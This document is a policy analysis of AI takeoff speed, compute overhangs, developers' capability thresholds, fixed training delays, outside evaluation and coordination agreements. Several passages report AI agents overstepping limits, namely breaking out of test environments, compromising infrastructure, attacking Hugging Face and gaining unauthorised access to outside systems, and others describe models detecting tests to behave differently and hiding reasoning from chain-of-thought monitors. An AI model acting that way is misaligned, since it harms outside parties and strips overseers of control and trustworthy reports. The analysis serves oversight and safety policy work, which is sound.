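A compute overhang is unused computing power that would let capability jump once someone uses it. If developers stopped work on AI for ten years while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much when they started again. Gains that would have been spread over five doublings could then arrive almost together. If developers had instead used better chips as they appeared, society would have seen the stages in between.

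This is a good argument against a long pause that lets chip production continue. It is a weaker argument for short timelines in general, because in 2023 developers were using far less computing power than they could eventually afford. The computing power used for notable training runs has recently been growing roughly 90-fold every three years, and a company that had built AGI in 2023 would still have had most of that growth ahead of it. Whether waiting enlarges the overhang depends on how much developers expand their use of chips in the meantime.

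OpenAI has since tried to increase the supply of computing power. Altman sought investors for new chip factories in 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. If the company had mainly wanted to limit the computing power available at the start of takeoff, it would have had little reason to do this.

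Many of OpenAI's chips run finished models for customers, and the company could move them to research when a model becomes able to do the research. These chips are an overhang even if they are in constant use, unlike the chips that OpenAI already uses to train models. A developer that uses 10 percent of its chips for research and 70 percent to serve customers could multiply its computing power for research by eight overnight by suspending its products. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumes this kind of switch.

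Iterative deployment therefore creates an overhang of its own. Each successful product pays for more chips, which the developer could later turn over to AI research. It would lose customers and revenue by switching, but in a fast takeoff it might think that worthwhile. Wanting more chips is much easier to explain as ordinary commercial ambition than as part of a plan to keep takeoff slow.

The same 2023 document contains a better remedy. OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. This would slow the approach to AGI even if faster progress now doesn't mean slower progress later. But the limit would also need to cover the chips used to serve customers.

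### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 relies on a similar but more carefully defined premise, "approximate continuity". This is the assumption that general capability will not jump by a large amount when the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, increase gradually. The assumption has some support from AI Impacts, which found no convincing argument that large jumps are especially likely for AI.

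The assumption of approximate continuity is compatible with a fast takeoff, as long as there are intermediate systems to study on the way. It doesn't limit how quickly capability can rise in calendar time. If a developer puts a million AI systems to work on research, research effort can rise a hundredfold in a few weeks, and capability could rise just as abruptly without violating the assumption. The team recognised that AI might speed up its own development, and wanted a plan that could handle considerable acceleration.

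Under this assumption, the team can test its safety methods at each new level of capability and correct the ones that begin to fail. It can also prepare for the next few levels and leave much stronger systems for later, which is why it could set superintelligence aside in 2025.

If a jump in capabilities occurred, Google DeepMind might train a model for which it had prepared no safeguards, and its successful tests on the previous model would be weak evidence about the new one. It would also be less able to use AI as a supervisor, because a model can usefully check the work of a slightly better model but may miss the mistakes or deceptions of a much better one.

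Safety methods can also stop working suddenly even when capability grows smoothly. Suppose each model is slightly better than the last at recognising when researchers are testing it. For several generations, the models might be wrong too often to act on their guesses. Then one model could recognise tests reliably enough to behave well in all of them and differently elsewhere. The tests would become nearly worthless, even though the model's general abilities had improved by only the usual amount.

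Mowshowitz calls such changes phase changes and thinks several have already happened. His candidates include GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. None of them caused a disaster, but these models were all too weak for a failed safeguard to be catastrophic, so they are poor evidence about what would happen with a much stronger one.

Lessons from earlier models may not carry over to later ones. In a small example from Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, the agents' successful method did not transfer cleanly to larger models. OpenAI accepts the general point in its 2025 document, where it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems. This qualification is sensible, but it doesn't give OpenAI a clear way to tell which lessons no longer apply.

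### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

Sutskever co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, but in 2024 he chose nearly the opposite approach. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, described itself as the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to release no intermediate products.

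The main attraction of holding back is freedom from commercial pressure. A company with customers has to respond to its rivals' launches, and each launch creates a deadline for the safety team. It also needs engineers and sales staff to support its products. Safe Superintelligence would have none of these distractions, and could "scale in peace". Rivals would also find it harder to copy a model they could not use, so the company's discoveries might do less to speed up the race.

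A company that holds back its models until the end still needs investors to fund it. Hetzner (2024) noted when Sutskever's company launched that it was unclear how it would pay its bills or earn its investors a return. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever about this in November 2025, he replied that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would become clear.

Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion by then. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, $3 billion would have lasted about six or seven months. Sutskever answered that larger companies spread their research across many projects and spend much of their money on serving customers. He also argued that researchers can show an idea is good without the largest computers, since those behind the original transformer used no more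 than 64 chips for any experiment. But Patel noted that people became convinced of the transformer only as they tried it at larger scales.

The company has had little trouble raising money so far. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A month earlier, it got access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

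A straight shot makes the most sense if takeoff will be fast. Products released a year before superintelligence might teach the developer little about it, and the revenue would arrive too late to matter. If takeoff is gradual, competitors can use several years of sales to buy more chips, and a company with no products may fall too far behind to build superintelligence. Sutskever said he might change the plan partly for this reason, since timelines could turn out to be long.

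The developer also gives up most of what it could learn from outsiders. Its staff can attack the model and run it in simulated companies, but they cannot observe how millions of people would misuse it or come to depend on it. Patel argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could think of no other product that engineers had made safe mostly by thinking about it.

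Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release. He compared the first superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so deployment would include a period of trial and error. This makes the plan less extreme than it sounds, but the trial and error would begin with a system that learns faster than any person. If that system were misaligned, the developer might not get a second attempt.

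By the time of the interview, Sutskever had moved some way towards iterative deployment. Asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he said "Maybe". He now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", because people find it very hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet. Reading an essay about powerful AI doesn't affect them the way seeing it does. He predicted that when AI visibly became powerful, companies would become much more cautious and governments more eager to act.

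This is a good argument for demonstrations, but it does not require selling a product. A laboratory could show a model to legislators and independent researchers without giving everyone access to it. Sutskever hedged about whether his change of mind would affect the company's plans. Globes reported in August 2026 that the company's first product might be close, so it may release something before it reaches superintelligence.

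### When the strongest model is not public

Iterative deployment has a weakness even when the developer intends to release every model. The developer can use a model internally before releasing it, so by the time outsiders learn about the model, it may have already helped build its successor.

Several releases in 2026 showed this gap. Early in the year, Anthropic kept Mythos mostly internal for a time. The US government later asked Anthropic to restrict access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. According to *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

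OpenAI had foreseen something like this in 2025, when it wrote that it might limit risky models to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. Giving selected users access first amounts to a new kind of staged release. In 2019 the company released a small model to everyone before a larger one, whereas in 2026 it released the full model to a few organisations before everyone else. Those organisations can look for dangerous capabilities and repair their defences before attackers get access. However, schools and small businesses cannot start adapting to the model until they can use it too.

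These cases show that a developer's strongest model is sometimes private, but they don't show how far ahead of the public models it usually is. Developers rarely announce when they finish training a model or begin to use it internally. METR's staff needed access to Anthropic's internal data to measure an acceleration that was much harder to see in the public models.

Inside the laboratory, a new model can start affecting AI research immediately. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding help sessions because AI agents now did much of the troubleshooting. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.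 Staff therefore still have many opportunities to notice problems, but they will have fewer as the agents improve.

Developers can also learn from this internal use. Mowshowitz distinguishes closed from open iterative deployment and thinks developers can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed deployment, because they have better options if something goes wrong. They can switch off a model on their own servers, but they can never recall published weights. Closed deployment is a weaker source of warnings, because the people who notice a fault work for the company that wants to use the model. It also doesn't help people outside the company prepare.

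How much the delay matters depends on the pace of progress. If a developer uses a model privately for three months, and outside researchers then need three more to find its important faults, their findings arrive six months after the developer began using it. The table shows how far the developer's best model could advance in those six months, in one month, and in nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release.

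| Delay before outside lessons arrive | Advance if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Advance if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 512 times |

The middle column again uses METR's doubling time for task length, which is only a rough guide to how different two models are. A lesson about one model may well still apply to a model that can do tasks three times as long, but this is much less certain for a model that can do tasks 64 times as long.

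Even at today's pace, developers do not describe every new model as a small step. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when the company released it in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Company presidents often promote new products this way, and Astra scored only two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. Astra may have been a large improvement for OpenAI's customers while advancing the frontier only slightly. Still, OpenAI cannot easily promise the public a generational leap while relying on each model being much like the last.

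A developer could try to keep each increase in capability small by releasing models more often. If it releases one every two months and capability doubles every 3.6 months, each model is about 1.5 times as capable as the last. If capability doubled every month, it would have to release a model every 17 days to keep the increases that size. Few outside researchers could finish a serious study in that time, and no legislature could respond. To give them more time to learn from each model, the developer would have to slow its internal work, for example by waiting before it uses a new model for research.

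## Limits that developers place on their own speed

A developer that wants to slow its own research can set a capability threshold or a fixed delay. With a threshold, the developer promises to add safeguards or stop once a model reaches a certain level of ability. With a fixed delay, it waits a set number of days or weeks before training its next model or putting a new one to work. A threshold doesn't slow research until a model reaches it, but someone has to notice when that happens. A fixed delay doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it holds up harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

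In his 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said that progress could speed up most when AI takes over AI research. Models might also gain extremely dangerous abilities at that point, and alignment methods that used to work might start to fail. He thought developers should then go cautiously and "plausibly very slowly", even though a developer that hurried at that point would gain the most over its rivals.

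### Thresholds for AI research ability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. The table describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as published in April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of 2026, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as published in September 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

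| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | High: the model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | Whether the pace of progress has doubled, with AI as a plausible cause | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
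| What must follow | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A Risk Report that assesses the danger, and a delay as needed while Anthropic has a significant lead | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal governance bodies |
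| If rivals do not stop | OpenAI may loosen its requirements if it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk | Anthropic no longer has to delay once it loses its significant lead | Google DeepMind notes that its measures protect society only if other developers take similar ones |

OpenAI's critical threshold could take effect very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could make progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. A model might meet the other test, being a superhuman research scientist, sooner, but it is less clear what evidence would show this.

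Anthropic's threshold is much lower, and METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached it. Outside reviews are also slow. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. The length of task that models can complete now doubles about every four months.

A developer can also change its own threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Such changes can be reasonable, because early thresholds were vague and researchers have since learned more about what to measure. But if a company can change a threshold as it gets close to reaching it, the limit depends mostly on the company's own good judgement.

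All three policies make allowances for rivals that don't stop. The usual justification is that if another company has already created a danger, one company's restraint does little to reduce it. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a second developer that hands its research to misaligned AI adds another chance of disaster. Thresholds for AI research are largely about loss of control, so the justification is weakest for those thresholds, which are also where these companies would be most tempted to use the allowance.

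### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed part of its work in the summer of 2026 because of security problems, not because a model reached a threshold for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

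Other research continued. OpenAI kept some computing power for reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August even for the Astra class, the most capable models, though it used most of that power to test the new protections.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework. It then required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI says that this rise made up for about 85 percent of the fall. For both percentages to be right, Astra-class models must have had about a quarter of the total beforehand:

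| Share of computing power, with the earlier total as 100 | Before | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | about 25 | about 10 |
| Other models | about 75 | about 88 |
| Total | 100 | about 98 |

A 59.2 percent cut for the most capable models reduced the total by only about 2 percent. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the chips that serve customers.

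The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* takes this as evidence that the computing power "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI largely agrees. It expects restricted computing power to be put to other uses, and wants discussions about the pace of AI to cover what those uses should be.

The restriction may still have worked as a security measure, because it kept a model with dangerous hacking skills in a safer environment. But it was a weak way to slow the research loop, because researchers could test training methods on other models and apply the successful ones to Astra later. To slow the whole loop, a limit would have to cover the total computing power used for research or AI's role in that research.

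OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the restrictions began. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that it was the first model OpenAI had rated critical for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the release didn't necessarily break the rules. But it suggests that reaching even a company's highest threshold may lead to a few weeks of extra security work rather than a long halt.

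### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants to slow down

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared minimum safety standards.

He worries most about generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. Developers have two practical ways to train for good behaviour, and he sees weaknesses in both. They can reward a model for following a written set of principles, which works well on average but may fail in unfamiliar situations. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents refrained from manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Developers can also train a model on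 text that encourages it to think like a well-behaved AI. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to use good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on checking the results. Its main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

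Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to build much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. AI could secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. Kahn calls the argument circular, since the proposed remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The criticism is a little unfair, because a developer could build the strongest model it can still monitor, use it for defence, and go no further until its monitoring improves. The argument is weaker when defence requires a model that nobody can yet monitor, and Pachocki doesn't say what OpenAI should do then.

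He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but gives no test for when that would be. His essay suggests one. OpenAI already runs evaluations that measure how far it can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, so it could publish the results and name a level below which it would stop scaling. The limit would then depend on how well the company can supervise its models, which is closer to the actual danger than how fast they are improving.

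The essay also shows how hard OpenAI finds it to slow down alone. Pachocki says OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics, for example, but it prioritizes automated AI research.

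### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has relied more on fixed delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he announced what the company had done.

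Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

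The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving their training methods while they wait, which should make the later run more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 7.6 months, waiting six weeks lets Anthropic get about 13 percent more out of the same chips. The delay is still a sacrifice, since the company gets its next model later and has to pay for its chips in the meantime, though it can use them for other work.

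Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause alone would do little to slow a takeoff, because Anthropic could still use its unreleased models for research. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and is trying out a 14-day wait. The wait begins once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During those 14 days, the company won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable.

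### How much a 14-day wait slows research

A fixed wait slows development little at today's pace but would slow it much more if progress accelerated, because the effect depends on the time between one model and the next. If that cycle takes 90 days and a 14-day wait adds its full length, the cycle grows to 104 days, about 16 percent longer. If AI researchers have cut the cycle to 14 days, the same wait doubles it to 28.

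Cycles as short as 14 days are a long way off, but today's cycles could shrink a lot. Davidson gave the example of a developer whose software had become 10,000 times as efficient. If the developer trained for one month instead of three, it would still get a 3,333-fold improvement and would have the new model two months sooner.

The 16 percent is an upper bound, because Anthropic's older models keep working during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does. In 14 days, the old model does as much as the new model would in 14/k days, so the wait delays research by only 14 × (1 − 1/k) days.

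| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Time lost | Increase in a 90-day cycle | Increase in a 14-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 3% | 17% |
| 2 times | 7 days | 8% | 50% |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 14% | 90% |
| The old model contributes nothing | 14 days | 16% | 100% |

A 14-day wait barely slows Anthropic if each new model is only moderately better at research than the last. It slows the company even less if it would have spent some of those days testing the model anyway. The wait slows Anthropic most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when researchers most need time to examine it.

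Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times, which takes Anthropic's shorter 14-day wait as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. The difference would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, however quickly AI does the research, while a 60-day wait allows up to six and a 90-day wait up to four. A longer wait would also leave time for a serious outside examination. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

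The rule is imprecise in two places. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and a company that releases many small improvements could argue that few of them do. Anthropic also has to separate capability research from safety research, and Pachocki points out that the two have often gone together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, began as a way to align models and became key to training useful AI assistants. A team that used the new model for safety research from the first day could easily discover something that also made the next model more capable.

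### What outsiders can check

A rival or government deciding whether to slow down needs to know that these limits are real. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of what an outsider can find out.

One of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

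This is a weak basis for going faster. If the risk is low because the models are limited, each improvement removes some of that protection, and Anthropic might not notice when too little is left.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't look for facts that it left out. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it let METR publish the criticism without redactions.

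On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and workspace. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could still redact non-public information. But METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any conclusion depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell where they had to trust METR.

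Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges notes that accounting rules would disqualify auditors with such close social ties to the people they audit. METR's criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, which partly addresses the concern about independence. They don't address its lack of authority, because METR can publish an objection but can't stop a training run.

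Even a fully independent evaluator could miss a lot. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during testing. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and missed one of the incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Six visitors can't read that many, so they would have to rely on automated searches, most likely using AI to read the records.

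Cotra (2026) thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of verification is less developed than discussion of it suggests. Companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them.

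Fixed delays are easier to verify than safety thresholds. Records can show whether anyone used a model for a certain kind of work before a certain date, while how to tell whether a model is aligned is still an open research question. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's usage logs could check most of the 14-day wait, except where compliance depends on the distinction between safety and capability research. Logs of chip use could similarly show whether pretraining began in January. A developer that wants its rivals to believe it is slowing down should therefore probably promise a fixed delay, even if a good threshold would be better for safety.

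### Whether a lone delay only gives away the lead

One objection to all these measures is that other developers keep going. If the leader stops for longer than its lead, the next company overtakes it, and the frontier is delayed only by the length of that lead. For example, if Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and waits six weeks, OpenAI reaches the frontier first, at most a month later than Anthropic would have. If the two are level, the wait doesn't delay the frontier at all. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

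Anthropic's policy didn't clearly require this delay, since the company promises to delay only while it has a significant lead. The delay is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than the policy is.

Amodei replies that a careful company can change what its competitors do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Events in 2026 give this some support. After Amodei committed Anthropic in September to accepting embedded evaluators, Altman called it a good idea and said that OpenAI would do the same. But hosting evaluators is a small burden compared with postponing a model. Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait only on 30 November, so it is too early to tell whether rivals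 will copy these more burdensome measures too. OpenAI did pause in July, but that was before Anthropic's measures and followed OpenAI's own security failure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race for superintelligence, since it tries to lead the race so that it can set an example. He thinks this is a poor trade because the example falls well short of what safety requires. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly. If he is right about second place, Anthropic would lose some influence, but not most of it, by falling a few weeks behind OpenAI.

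A delay can also protect a lead. Anthropic used part of its delay to secure its model weights, and their theft could erase far more than six weeks of advantage. Any leader therefore has good reason to pause for security work, even if its rivals don't. This doesn't justify pausing for alignment research in the same way, because a company can lose its lead while it makes its models safer.

Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A self-interested company in the lead might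 well want everyone to slow down together, because it would keep its lead, but it would have less reason to delay its own training by six weeks without an agreement, as Anthropic then did.

A company that delays alone will also fall further behind if takeoff is fast. At today's doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival's capability grows about 1.3-fold in six weeks. If capability doubled every month, it would grow about 2.6-fold. A company that could stop alone in November 2026 without falling too far behind might not risk it a year later. This is one reason Amodei now wants the law to impose waiting periods on every frontier developer.

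## Agreements and laws to slow every developer together

If every frontier developer slowed down by the same amount, none would fall behind the others and all would have more time for safety work. But each would do even better by secretly carrying on while the others kept to the agreement, and a developer that suspects its rivals of doing this has little reason to slow down itself.

A simple game shows what inspections and penalties can change when two developers have agreed to slow down. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats and gets ahead, it gets 4 and the one left behind gets 0. If both race openly, each gets 1. If an inspector catches a developer cheating, the agreement collapses into an open race, and the cheater may also face a penalty.

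| Enforcement | Choice | If the rival slows | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | 3 | 0 |
| None | Cheat | 4 | 1 |
| 50% chance of detection, no penalty | Slow | 3 | 0.5 |
| 50% chance of detection, no penalty | Cheat | 2.5 | 1 |
| 50% chance of detection, penalty of 2 | Slow | 3 | 0.5 |
| 50% chance of detection, penalty of 2 | Cheat | 1.5 | 0 |

Without enforcement, a developer does better by cheating on an agreement to slow down, whatever its rival does. With inspections alone, slowing down is the better choice only if the developer trusts its rival to slow down too. With both inspections and a penalty for cheating, slowing down is better even if the developer expects its rival to cheat.

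A faster takeoff makes cheating more attractive, because a secret head start is worth more. If getting ahead were worth 8 instead of 4, a developer facing a 50 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 2 could expect 3.5 from cheating on an honest rival, which beats the 3 it gets for slowing down. The penalty would have to be more than 3 to deter cheating, and any penalty deters only if someone will still be strong enough to impose it. A faster takeoff also makes an open race more dangerous, so both developers need the agreement more, but each is still tempted to cheat.

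Inspectors would also have less time to catch cheating. Suppose an agreement limits every developer to one doubling of capability every 7.2 months, half of today's pace on METR's measure. The table shows how far ahead a developer that cheated would be when inspectors caught it.

| Time until detection | Cheat doubles every 3.6 months | Cheat doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
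| 3 months | 1.3 times | 6 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 36 times |

Quarterly inspections would probably be good enough at today's pace. They would be far too slow if AI researchers could double capability every month.

### Promises that depend on other developers

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, said the company expected to slow down or pause for a while if its closest competitors did the same and it could verify that they had. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but didn't propose answers.

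Anthropic gives up nothing under this offer until someone builds a way to verify a slowdown, and "we expect that we would" is not a binding promise. But rivals can learn from the offer that Anthropic would rather slow down with them than race, which they need to know before they can trust an agreement. Anthropic also promised to help build the verification systems. It expects this to be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. The arms-control systems it treats as precedents, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build.

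A month later, employees of competing companies asked the US government to help with the same problem. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatures by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows, without ending development. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them.

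The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. The statement commits nobody to anything, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the companies would accept a real limit. But rivals can build the tools together while they still disagree about when to use them, and the tools will be of little use if work starts only once everyone agrees there is an emergency.

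On 30 November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", in the words of the company's post. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

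To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way of writing a model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Here the loss is the average per token. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and an inspector could test every company's models on the same secret text, adjusting for how each model divides text into tokens.

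Perplexity would still be a poor limit on its own. It mostly reflects pretraining, so a developer could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning while barely changing its score. Models also already predict text better than people do, so perplexity can rank models against each other but can't measure how far one exceeds people at running a company or designing a weapon, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Perplexity would work better as a limit on pretraining, alongside separate tests of whether people can still monitor the model.

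Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, since the proposal doesn't include a numerical limit, an enforcer or a penalty. OpenAI could reply that a limit it chose alone would bind only itself, and that society should decide the limits on superintelligence. But it could have suggested an initial numerical limit for other developers to debate.

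### A legal waiting period

Amodei's proposals of the same day are more specific. He wants a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a deliberate pace for the frontier as a whole. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. A rule that applied only to public releases would not cover a takeoff inside a laboratory.

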